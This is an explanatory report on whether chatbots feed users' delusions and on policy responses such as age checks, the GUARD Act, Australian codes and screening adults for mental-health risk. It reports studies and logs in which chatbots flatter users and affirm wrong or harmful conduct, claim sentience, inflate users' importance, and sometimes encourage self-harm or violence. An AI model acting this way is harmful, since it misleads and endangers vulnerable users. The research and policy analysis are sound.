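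Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of a false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and in half of conversations when every reply was sycophantic. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled the user less often than the sycophantic one.

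Preventing the chatbot from lying reduced the problem but did not end it, because the chatbot could still choose which of its two true facts to mention. When vaccines are safe, a randomly chosen fact points to danger 40% of the time, but at least one of two facts does so 64% of the time. Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, she was still misled more often than by an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, she could detect the flattery more easily.

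The simulation shows that a loop can arise without any mental illness or faulty reasoning. It cannot show how often this happens to real people, because they can ask a friend or a doctor, while the simulated user hears only from the chatbot. Psychiatrists also define delusions as beliefs that stay fixed despite contrary evidence, but the simulated user would change her mind given enough good evidence. The model may therefore explain how someone becomes confident of a strange idea better than it explains why a patient cannot give it up.

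### Experiments on sycophancy

The loop only works if chatbots validate users more than other people would and if that validation changes what users think. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

Researchers gave 11 language models requests for advice and descriptions of people's conduct, and found that the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than human respondents did. This figure is probably a difference in percentage points, because a ratio would have been impossible to calculate for one set of questions, where the human approval rate was zero. That set came from a Reddit forum, and the community had judged every poster in it to be in the wrong. The models sided with these posters in 51% of cases.

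The 49% figure covers users' actions in general, so it doesn't measure how much more often chatbots approve of harmful conduct. Cheng and colleagues tested harmful conduct separately, using 6,560 statements about actions such as deception, forgery and self-harm. The models endorsed the action 47% of the time, but there is no human figure for comparison. The 47% also excludes replies that neither clearly approved nor disapproved, which left only 1,432 replies for the median model.

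The second part of the research tested the effect of sycophancy on 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right (a 25% increase) and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (a 10% decrease). The effects were larger in two other experiments, in which participants read a reply to an imagined conflict. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again, which is relevant to dependence as well as delusions.

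The effects persisted after Cheng and colleagues accounted for personality, demographics and familiarity with AI, so they conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. But the experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may have arisen because criticism made people humbler rather than because flattery made them surer of themselves. Feeling justified in a quarrel is also very different from believing that one is a prophet. The experiments support one step of the loop, that validation increases confidence, over a single conversation. No experiment has shown that repeating this step for weeks produces a delusion.

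### What 19 chat logs contain

The closest study of real cases is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers reached many of them through the Human Line Project, a support group. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

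Researchers read samples of the chat logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as suicidal thoughts or a claim to be conscious. A language model then scored how well each code fitted every message, using the three messages before it as context.

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. A few people contributed a very large share of the messages, and counting each participant equally lowers the figure, though it stays above 70%. Sycophancy is defined broadly here and includes summarising what the user has just said, which any good listener does and the chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages. More worryingly, 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. In 21.2%, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages.

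Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both talk longer and write more romantically.

The logs also include 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged it or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. They discouraged violence after only 16.7% of 82 messages about hurting others. How often they encouraged it is unclear, because Moore and colleagues give 17% in one place and 33% in another. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

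To check the labels, the researchers took, for each code, ten messages the software had flagged and ten random ones, 560 in all. Three people judged each message without seeing the software's answer. The software matched the majority in 77.9% of cases. Its kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the human judges.

However, the software mostly erred by applying codes too often. Among the randomly chosen messages, it applied a code 49 times, while a majority of the human coders did so only 25 times. The percentages for sycophancy and sentience may therefore be too high, although accuracy varied a lot from code to code. The counts of suicidal and violent messages are more reliable, because two researchers read every message the software had flagged and removed those flagged by mistake.

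Even perfect labels would not establish that the chatbots caused the harm. Everyone in the sample had reported harm, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The study has no comparison group of people who used the same model as heavily and stayed well. Those people might have received similar flattery, since Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in many kinds of ordinary exchanges. The logs also came without medical records, so each person's earlier condition is largely unknown.

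### Who leads, the user or the chatbot?

The order of the messages provides some further evidence. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs of the same 19 people to test whether the chatbot only echoed the user or also influenced them. The paper's statistical model uses all the earlier messages to predict whether the next one will endorse a delusion, with each message's influence fading over time. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user from the model made its predictions of the users' messages significantly worse, which would not be expected if chatbots only echoed users.

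Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and overtook the users' effect after about two turns. The largest influence overall was the chatbot's effect on itself. On average, its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that a later reply would endorse a delusion. Once a model has called a user's theory a breakthrough, that judgement becomes part of the input for its next reply. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to set off sharp increases in delusional content and chatbots keep it going.

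This is better evidence for the loop than a count of sycophantic messages, but it does not prove cause. If a user becomes more manic over a night, both sides of the conversation could grow more delusional without the chatbot affecting the illness. The labels may also be inaccurate. The software classified each message using the three preceding messages as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment could settle the question, and that deliberately inducing long delusional episodes would be unethical.

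### Whether replies change with the user's risk

A chatbot could contribute more to the harm if it responded worse to the people most at risk. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this using about 47,000 conversational turns. These came from 145 usable transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, and 386 from a study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. They sorted user messages into five kinds, such as distress or a statement of belief, and replies into seven, such as advice, agreement or a follow-up question. They then estimated how likely each platform was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message.

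They also divided users into higher-risk and lower-risk groups according to questionnaires about depression, anxiety and loneliness. The results differ by platform:

| Platform | Replies to higher-risk users, compared with lower-risk users |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Fewer follow-up questions about distress with an outside cause (27 percentage points lower) |
| Replika | More follow-up questions about inner distress (26 points higher) and less agreement with beliefs (13 points lower) |
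| Character.AI | No clear difference when users were distressed |

In this audit, Replika was, if anything, more careful with vulnerable people, so the results don't support a general claim that chatbots give them worse replies. Chu and colleagues call all the comparisons by risk exploratory because some groups were small, and none passed their strictest statistical test. Depressed people may write different messages, so the differences don't show that the software detects who is depressed.

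The change over time in GPT-4.1's replies is more robust. Each week, the model became about eight percentage points less likely to ask follow-up questions about inner distress, and it increasingly set limits or referred people elsewhere. Chu and colleagues regard this as a gradual withdrawal from the user. But a referral may be the right reply to someone who is still distressed after three weeks, and the audit did not assess whether the replies helped.

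### The argument that the illness comes first

Many psychiatrists and psychologists doubt that the role of chatbots in delusions is new. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, radio and television into their delusions. In 1919, a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that a machine was controlling them from a distance. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* lists more recent examples, including delusions about hacked phones, implanted microchips and living in a reality show. Such delusions aren't evidence that television causes schizophrenia, and now that chatbots are widely used, we should expect them to appear in delusions too.

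A second part of the argument is that the illness may come first and heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom of it, a possibility known as reverse causation. Someone who is becoming ill may sleep badly, avoid other people and develop an urgent interest in strange ideas, which a chatbot will discuss at any hour. There is some evidence for this. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that people at elevated risk of psychosis are more likely to use digital media in problematic ways. The Danish man who uploaded his diary may be an example. The same reasoning applies to suicide, and OpenAI relies on it in its defence against the Raine family's lawsuit.

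The historical argument explains well why so many of these delusions are about AI, but it is less convincing as an account of what happened in the conversations. Unlike a man who wrongly thinks a newsreader is sending him messages, the people in Moore and colleagues' study really did receive replies that supported their beliefs. One came to believe that they had invented a way to see into the future, after the chatbot had explained some physics incorrectly. Another showed the chatbot articles that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. Unlike a radio, the chatbot could respond, and it dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something secret. Carlbring and Andersson themselves accept that a chatbot's ability to converse may change the risk, and they recommend designing chatbots that do not endorse improbable beliefs.

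Reverse causation is harder to rule out, because nearly all existing studies begin with people who are already ill. It remains a good reason to doubt that chatbots make many healthy people psychotic. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) describes chatbots as something that may shape an illness in people who are already vulnerable, and makes no claim about cause.

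But reverse causation only explains why an ill person starts talking to a chatbot, and the replies can still harm them after that. Noah's user was psychotic before his long evenings with the chatbot, but its advice about his medication could have made him worse. The evidence that chatbots can worsen or prolong an illness is therefore stronger than the evidence that they start one. If people who are becoming ill do seek out chatbots, operators should also expect them to be overrepresented among their heaviest users.

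## Restricting users by age

Most proposals to keep people away from chatbots are about children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American state legislatures and criticizes many of them for copying age checks and blanket bans from social media law. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that technology companies help fund.

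An age limit makes sense only if four claims are true:

1. Minors are more susceptible than adults to harm from chatbots.
2. Operators can establish users' ages accurately enough.
3. Keeping minors off a chatbot, or off some of its features, prevents harm.
4. The losses to minors and adults are an acceptable price.

### Are minors more susceptible?

The reported cases are too unrepresentative to answer this question, so the case for an age limit depends largely on general research about adolescence.

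In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Reasoning and memory reached adult levels at about 16, but traits such as impulse control and resistance to peer pressure kept maturing past 18. A 16-year-old may therefore understand that a chatbot is software and still struggle to stop using it late at night.

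This is a reasonable basis for worrying about emotional dependence in teenagers, but a weaker one for worrying about delusions, because psychotic disorders most often begin in the late teens and twenties. An age limit of 18 would stop protecting people just as their risk of psychosis was rising.

Supporters of an age limit can defend it without claiming that chatbots are more dangerous for children than for adults. We let adults take risks with their own lives, but a child's consent counts for less, so the state may step in to protect children. However, the same reasoning could support leaving the decision to parents. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* criticises the best-known federal bill because it gives parents no way to consent and treats a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike. Mullin (2026) objects to a rival bill that relies on parental control,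 arguing in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that families differ.

### How operators establish age

The cheapest way to check a user's age is to ask for a date of birth or have the user tick a box, but nothing stops a 12-year-old from claiming to be 30.

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the operating system of a phone or computer, rather than each app, to ask for the user's age or date of birth during setup. Apps can then request a signal that gives one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and adult. A developer that receives the signal is legally considered to know the user's age range, which matters because some child-protection rules apply only to users whom a company knows to be children. But the Act does not require proof of age, so the signal will be wrong if the person setting up the device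 enters a false age. It will probably work best for young children whose parents set up their devices.

Behavioural prediction requires no action from most users. A model learns which patterns distinguish minors' accounts from adults' and estimates how likely an account is to belong to a minor. OpenAI began introducing such a system in ChatGPT in January 2026. It uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and how they use the service over time. The system has little data on new accounts, and it might mistake an adult student for a minor.

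In facial age estimation, the user takes a selfie and a model estimates their age from it, without needing to identify them. Because the estimate is imprecise, operators can set the pass mark well above the legal limit. With a pass mark of 25, most 17-year-olds would fail, but so would most 20-year-olds, who would then have to prove their age in some other way.

Operators can check a user's date of birth on a passport or driving licence. Software checks that the document looks genuine and usually compares its photograph with a selfie to stop teenagers from using a parent's document. This is generally the most accurate method, but also the most intrusive, and some adults have no suitable document. Operators can try an easier check first and request a document only if the result is inconclusive.

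### How often the checks are wrong

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six facial age estimation programs in 2024, using about 11.5 million photographs from government files. The average error on visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in 2014. The programs were almost always less accurate on women's faces than on men's. An error of three years matters mainly for users near the age limit, because a program can mistake a 16-year-old for an adult.

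In an Australian government trial that reported in 2025, facial age estimation wrongly rejected about 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds when the age limit was 16. Errors are therefore most common among people near the limit, and an average over all ages understates the error rate for this group.

Chatbot operators have disclosed much less. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's age prediction had at one stage misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. That figure would be easier to interpret with the share of adults it misclassified as minors, because an operator can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other.

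Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 100,000 of which belong to minors. A check that misses 10% of the minors admits 10,000 of them. If it also misclassifies 5% of the 900,000 adults, it restricts 45,000 people who should have full access (false positives). The table adds two more invented cases, one with a stricter pass mark and one with fewer minors.

| Illustrative service | Minors admitted | Minors restricted | Adults restricted | Adults' share of everyone restricted |
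|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors; check misses 10% of minors and misclassifies 5% of adults | 10,000 | 90,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| 100,000 minors; stricter check misses 5% and misclassifies 12% | 5,000 | 95,000 | 108,000 | 53% |
| 20,000 minors; check misses 10% and misclassifies 5% | 2,000 | 18,000 | 49,000 | 73% |

An appeal process would help the adults. If four-fifths of the 45,000 in the first row proved their age with a document, only 9,000 would remain restricted, but the other 36,000 would have had to hand over identity documents to correct the company's mistake.

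Whether an age check is accurate enough depends on what happens to the people it misclassifies. A 5% error rate may be tolerable if misclassified adults get a more cautious chatbot until they appeal. It is much harder to defend if they lose a companion chatbot they have talked to every day for two years.

### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 30 April 2026, by 22 votes to 0, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The committee also rewrote the bill, so some descriptions of it are out of date. The original required accounts and age checks for almost every chatbot, but the amended text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), requires them only for an "AI companion".

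An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user and meets one of two further conditions. The first is that it persistently suggests affection or attachment, or engages in interactions involving the user's emotional disclosures. The second is that it has a persistent persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Character.AI's characters easily fit this definition. ChatGPT is harder to classify because it is a general assistant, but Adam Raine made emotional disclosures to it for months. A court would have to decide whether its replies simulated a relationship or emotional interaction.

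The bill would take effect 180 days after enactment, when operators would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. New users would have to do the same when signing up, and operators would have to repeat the check periodically. The amended text does not require a check every time someone talks to a companion, although The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* describes one.

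A typed date of birth would not be enough. Operators could accept a government ID, or age information from a bank, operating-system or app-store account if it came from verified identification. They could also use any other commercially reasonable method of determining whether someone is an adult. Facial estimation might qualify, but California's device signal probably would not by itself, because it can rely on an unverified date of birth.

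The bill would set a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation for breaking its rules on accounts, age checks, disclosures or minors' access. It would also create two criminal offences, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation. One covers chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or make certain sexual material available to them, and the other covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors into suicide, self-harm or violence. Both offences apply to chatbots in general and require the company to have known of the danger or recklessly disregarded it.

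Hawley calls the bill "targeted" and says it does not ban chatbots for children, as Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. A few days before the committee vote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that companies facing heavy fines would not "parse small distinctions" and would shut minors out of ordinary tools too. The narrower text partly addresses this objection, but a cautious company could still exclude minors from a general assistant to avoid arguing over the definition.

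Australia offers a precedent for such caution. When new age rules for sexual material took effect there, the pornography company Aylo decided to offer only "safe for work" content on its free services, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites*. Aylo could have checked ages instead, which would have let adults keep their access.

The GUARD Act has not become law. In June 2026, it was waiting for a vote of the full Senate, and a companion bill was before the House. The House passed a different package that month, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee later advanced four competing proposals, some about chatbots.

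In November, supporters of child-safety legislation were hoping to pass a Hawley bill about lawsuits over child sexual exploitation as part of the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). That bill is separate from the GUARD Act. If the GUARD Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

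### Character.AI, OpenAI and Australia

In October 2025, before any federal law required it, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit gradually. The ban removed the feature most likely to create a relationship, but teenagers could keep their accounts and use the characters in other ways, such as making stories and videos.

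OpenAI lets teenagers keep open-ended chat but changes the replies. If its system predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and sexual or romantic roleplay. OpenAI applies the same settings when it is unsure of a user's age, and a misclassified adult can restore full access by verifying their age. Misclassifying an adult therefore does less harm than it would under Character.AI's policy or the GUARD Act. But a lonely teenager can still talk to ChatGPT for hours, so the protection depends on how well the teenage settings work.

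Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes, most of which took effect on 9 March 2026, cover companion chatbots that can produce material such as sexually explicit content. According to the regulator, eSafety, operators must either prevent their chatbots from generating such content or check users' ages. They must also provide crisis and mental health information. Breaching a direction to comply can cost up to A$49.5 million. According to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, age checks must be "accurate, robust, fair and reliable", and adults keep access to legal adult material.

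These codes do not set a minimum age for chatbots. A 12-year-old may use a companion that cannot produce age-restricted material, even if the child becomes strongly attached to it. A separate Australian law sets a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts.

In October 2026 Australia's House of Representatives tried to address attachment directly by amending the Digital Duty of Care Bill. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) reports that the amendment covered chatbot conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence" in place of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment did not prohibit children from using chatbots. It therefore resembles a design rule for children's products more than an age limit.

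Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care bill on 25 November (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The law covers chatbot providers and gives them specific obligations towards under-18s. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) puts the maximum fine at A$109 million or 5% of global revenue. The government intends the duty to replace the existing codes after a transition (Office of Impact Analysis, *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*), which in June it expected to last 12 months (Maguire, 2026, *Australian government advancing plans for 'digital duty of care' legislation*).

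### Does exclusion prevent harm?

To find out whether age restrictions protect teenagers, researchers would need to compare teenagers who lose a companion chatbot with similar teenagers who keep it. Without such a comparison, the case for exclusion rests mostly on the common-sense argument that a chatbot cannot harm a child who never talks to it. However, a child who loses access to one chatbot may look for another.

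Age checks for pornography give some idea of how people respond. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang and colleagues studied Google searches in American states that had introduced such checks. Searches fell by 51% for the largest site that complied, but rose by 48% for the largest site that did not and by 24% for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location.

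These figures measure searches rather than visits and do not distinguish teenagers from adults. But they suggest that when only some sites follow a rule, many people go to the others. For chatbots, the alternative may be a small foreign service with no crisis protocol, or an open model running on the teenager's own computer. A teenager might also move to a general assistant, which could be safer or less safe than the companion chatbot it replaces.

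Supporters can reply that a barrier can be useful without stopping everyone. It may deter a curious 11-year-old, even if a determined 17-year-old will probably get round it. eSafety's *Swimming between the digital flags* describes children as young as 10 spending up to five hours a day with sexualised companions, and even an imperfect barrier could help that group. Users who switch to a new chatbot also start without the months of shared history that made the old one hard to leave.

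Enforcement of age limits can also improve. In July 2026, seven months after Australia's social media age limit took effect, the country's House of Representatives passed a bill to strengthen its enforcement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*.

Exclusion may also cause harm. Suddenly losing access could be painful for a teenager who already depends on a chatbot, which is a good reason to phase out access, as Character.AI did. The GUARD Act includes no phase-out for existing users, because it would freeze their accounts the day it took effect.

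### What adults and teenagers lose

Age checks reduce adults' anonymity. This matters more for chatbots than for most websites because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, sex lives and debts. EFF's *Tell Congress Oppose the GUARD Act* warns that companies would collect sensitive identity data, that people would speak less freely, and that adults who could not prove their age would lose access. Identity data collected for age checks can leak. In October 2025, the messaging service Discord disclosed a breach at a contractor that may have exposed identity documents of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

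A law that requires age checks can also limit what data companies collect. The GUARD Act would require them to collect as little as necessary, encrypt it in transit and delete it when it is no longer needed, and would forbid them to sell it. Australia's social media law goes further by requiring platforms to offer an alternative to government identification, according to the Australian Labor Party's *Social media reforms to protect our kids online pass Parliament* (2024). An outside company could also check a document and tell the operator only that the user is over 18. These measures reduce the privacy risk, but users would still have to trust promises they cannot check. Some may stop confiding in a chatbot anyway, including people who have told nobody else that they are suicidal.

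A ban could deprive isolated teenagers of support. ITIF argues that young people use companions for advice, emotional support and practice at social skills, and that most treat them as tools. The best evidence that companions can help comes from adults. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and relied on the students' own accounts. Still, if even a few teenagers have a similar experience, a ban would do serious harm that would not show up in lawsuits.

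A supporter of age restrictions might answer that a companion chatbot prolongs isolation by making it bearable. This is plausible for teenagers who have someone else to turn to, but a teenager who is afraid to talk to their parents may not have anyone. Mandatory parental consent would not help that teenager either, whereas OpenAI's approach would preserve some access.

Age limits also leave adults such as Soelberg unprotected. Lawmakers can still use an age limit to protect children and combine it with other rules. But separating users by age can encourage a company to relax its safeguards for adults, which could put a lonely adult at greater risk than before the age check existed. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company planned to allow erotica for verified adults once age-gating was in place, but it later postponed the plan.

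### What *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* permits

Age limits in the United States must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Adults have a constitutional right to see such material and minors do not, so the central question was how strictly courts should review the law's burden on adults.

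Under strict scrutiny, a government must show that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and most laws fail. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy. A law survives this test if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Thomas reasoned that a state's power to keep this material from children includes the power to demand proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the law required strict scrutiny because it burdened adults' speech based on its content.

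The decision gives states good grounds to require age checks before a chatbot produces explicit sexual material. It provides much less support for a ban on companions, because children have a right to read most of what a companion writes. A closer precedent may be *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. ITIF expects the GUARD Act to fail in court for similar reasons, since it restricts a wide range of speech and is not content-neutral.

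Supporters can argue that a companion ban regulates what a product does, and that simulating a relationship is not the same as expressing an idea. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech at all. In May 2025 Anne Conway, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case, declined to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was speech. But she is a trial judge, so her ruling does not bind other judges. The GUARD Act's definition also refers to responses "suggesting affection or attachment", which a court could easily see as a rule about content.

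If strict scrutiny applied, the lack of evidence about exclusion would become a legal problem. In *Brown*, the Court faulted California for relying on studies that showed a correlation between violent games and aggression but did not prove that the games caused it. Most research on teenagers and companion chatbots has the same weakness. The amended GUARD Act states that protecting children from companions is "a compelling governmental interest", but a court would want evidence that a ban was necessary. The committee also added a severability clause, so if a court struck down the ban on companions, the offences covering sexual content and self-harm could remain in force.

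## Restricting adults because of their mental health

A rule that keeps adults away from chatbots for the sake of their mental health needs a stronger justification than an age limit does. Adults have more right than children to take risks with their own lives. Mental health is also harder to verify than the date of birth on a passport, because mental illness comes and goes and no document can show that someone is well today.

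### Five kinds of limit

The possible measures differ in who makes the decision and how the limit ends:

| Measure | What happens | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by diagnosis | People with a listed disorder, such as schizophrenia, cannot have an account | A legislature or the operator | Possibly never, since many such diagnoses are lifelong |
| Screening and blocking | Software scans conversations for signs of danger, and the operator suspends accounts | The operator, or occasionally a court | The user wins an appeal, or a court order expires |
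| Crisis limit | The user keeps the account but loses features such as memory or roleplay | The operator, usually through automatic rules | The signs of crisis pass, or a fixed period runs out |
| Self-exclusion | The operator locks users out at their own request | The user | The period the user chose runs out |
| Clinician-agreed limit | A care plan includes rules for using chatbots | Patient and clinician, or the clinician alone if the patient is too ill to decide | They lift it as the patient recovers |

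Excluding people by diagnosis is the crudest approach. An operator would have to see medical records or trust people's answers on a sign-up form, and would still miss anyone whose first episode began after they joined. Screening is based on a person's current state, so it could in principle catch those people. Its weakness is that the conditions it is meant to detect are rare.

### Why most flags would be wrong

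Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurate a screening test is. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 0.15% of whom are at acute risk, and the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The 0.15% figure is OpenAI's estimate of the share of users whose conversations in a given week explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning.

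- Of the 1,500 people at risk, it flags 1,350 and misses 150.
- Of the 998,500 others, it wrongly flags 1%, or 9,985 people.
- It therefore flags 11,335 people in all, and only 12% of the flags are right.

The result is worse for rarer conditions. The second row below uses 0.07%, OpenAI's estimate for possible psychosis or mania:

| Share at risk | People at risk | Correct flags | People missed | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
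|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1,500 | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.07% | 700 | 630 | 70 | 9,993 | 6% |

In the first row, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.86% for even half the flags to be correct. At its current specificity, the test would wrongly flag about 8 million people on a service with 800 million weekly users.

The operator would also repeat the test every week. If the errors fell at random, about 41% of people who were never at risk would get at least one wrong flag in a year. Real errors would cluster, so fewer people would get a wrong flag, but some, such as a novelist writing about suicide, would probably get one repeatedly.

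Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the operator does next. If it displays a crisis line, which some laws already require, a wrongly flagged user loses a few seconds. If it closes the account, more than seven people lose access by mistake for every one it identifies correctly. Closures would then do more good than harm only if they helped each person at risk at least seven times as much as they hurt each person wrongly flagged. At 0.07% the ratio is about 16 to 1. A closure might not help the person at risk at all, since they may have confided in nobody but the chatbot.

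A crisis limit falls between these two responses. Losing the chatbot's memory or roleplay features for a few days would annoy a novelist, but the chatbot would still work.

Human review would make the flags more accurate. If reviewers upheld 90% of the correct flags and dismissed 95% of the wrong ones, 1,215 correct and 499 wrong flags would remain, so 71% of the remaining flags would be correct. But reviewers would have to read the private conversations of 11,335 people, most of them in no danger. On a service with 800 million users, they would have to read those of about 9 million people a week.

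### A court order to keep one account blocked

Reviewers can also misjudge the users for whom a restriction matters most. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her, partly by writing fake psychological reports about her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), she alleges that OpenAI's software flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it, and that a member of the safety team decided the next day that the deactivation was a mistake.

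Police arrested the man in January 2026, and a court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. In April the court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to transfer him there from jail. OpenAI suspended his account on 8 April, and Doe sued the next day. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn, of the San Francisco Superior Court, ordered the company to keep its suspension in place until a hearing on 6 May.

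In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026), Doe's lawyers asked the court to bar the man from every OpenAI product and make the company ensure that he had not opened new accounts. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* reports that OpenAI accepted the block but rejected their other requests. The lawsuit also seeks safeguards against reinforcing delusions, so Doe is asking for redesign as well as restriction.

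The man was not a party to the case and had no chance to object. OpenAI raised his interests by citing *Packingham v. North Carolina*, the 2017 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a law barring registered sex offenders from social media. The company argued that blocking someone from ChatGPT for every purpose was similarly too broad.

In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Eugene Volokh, a law professor who writes on free speech, agrees that the procedure raises serious First Amendment concerns. He allows that an emergency order might be justified where a court has found that someone committed a crime and is seriously ill. He adds that the First Amendment would not stop OpenAI from closing the account on its own. A company can therefore exclude people much more freely than a judge can, and without giving them a hearing.

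This order does little to support excluding people for their own good. It was meant to protect Doe, and the state can restrain someone who threatens others without deciding that he is unable to choose for himself.

Blocks are also easy to evade. Edelson PC (2026), the firm representing Doe, has sued OpenAI over a February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. The firm alleges that OpenAI deactivated the attacker's account eight months earlier for planning gun violence, and that the attacker opened a second account and continued. To prevent this, an operator would have to verify every new user's identity, which would reduce privacy as much as strict age checks do.

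### The lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder

Excluding users by diagnosis is meant to protect people like Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian. He learned in 2024 that he had bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), he began using ChatGPT in August 2023 for meal plans, weightlifting and career advice, and by autumn 2024 he had told it about his diagnosis and medication.

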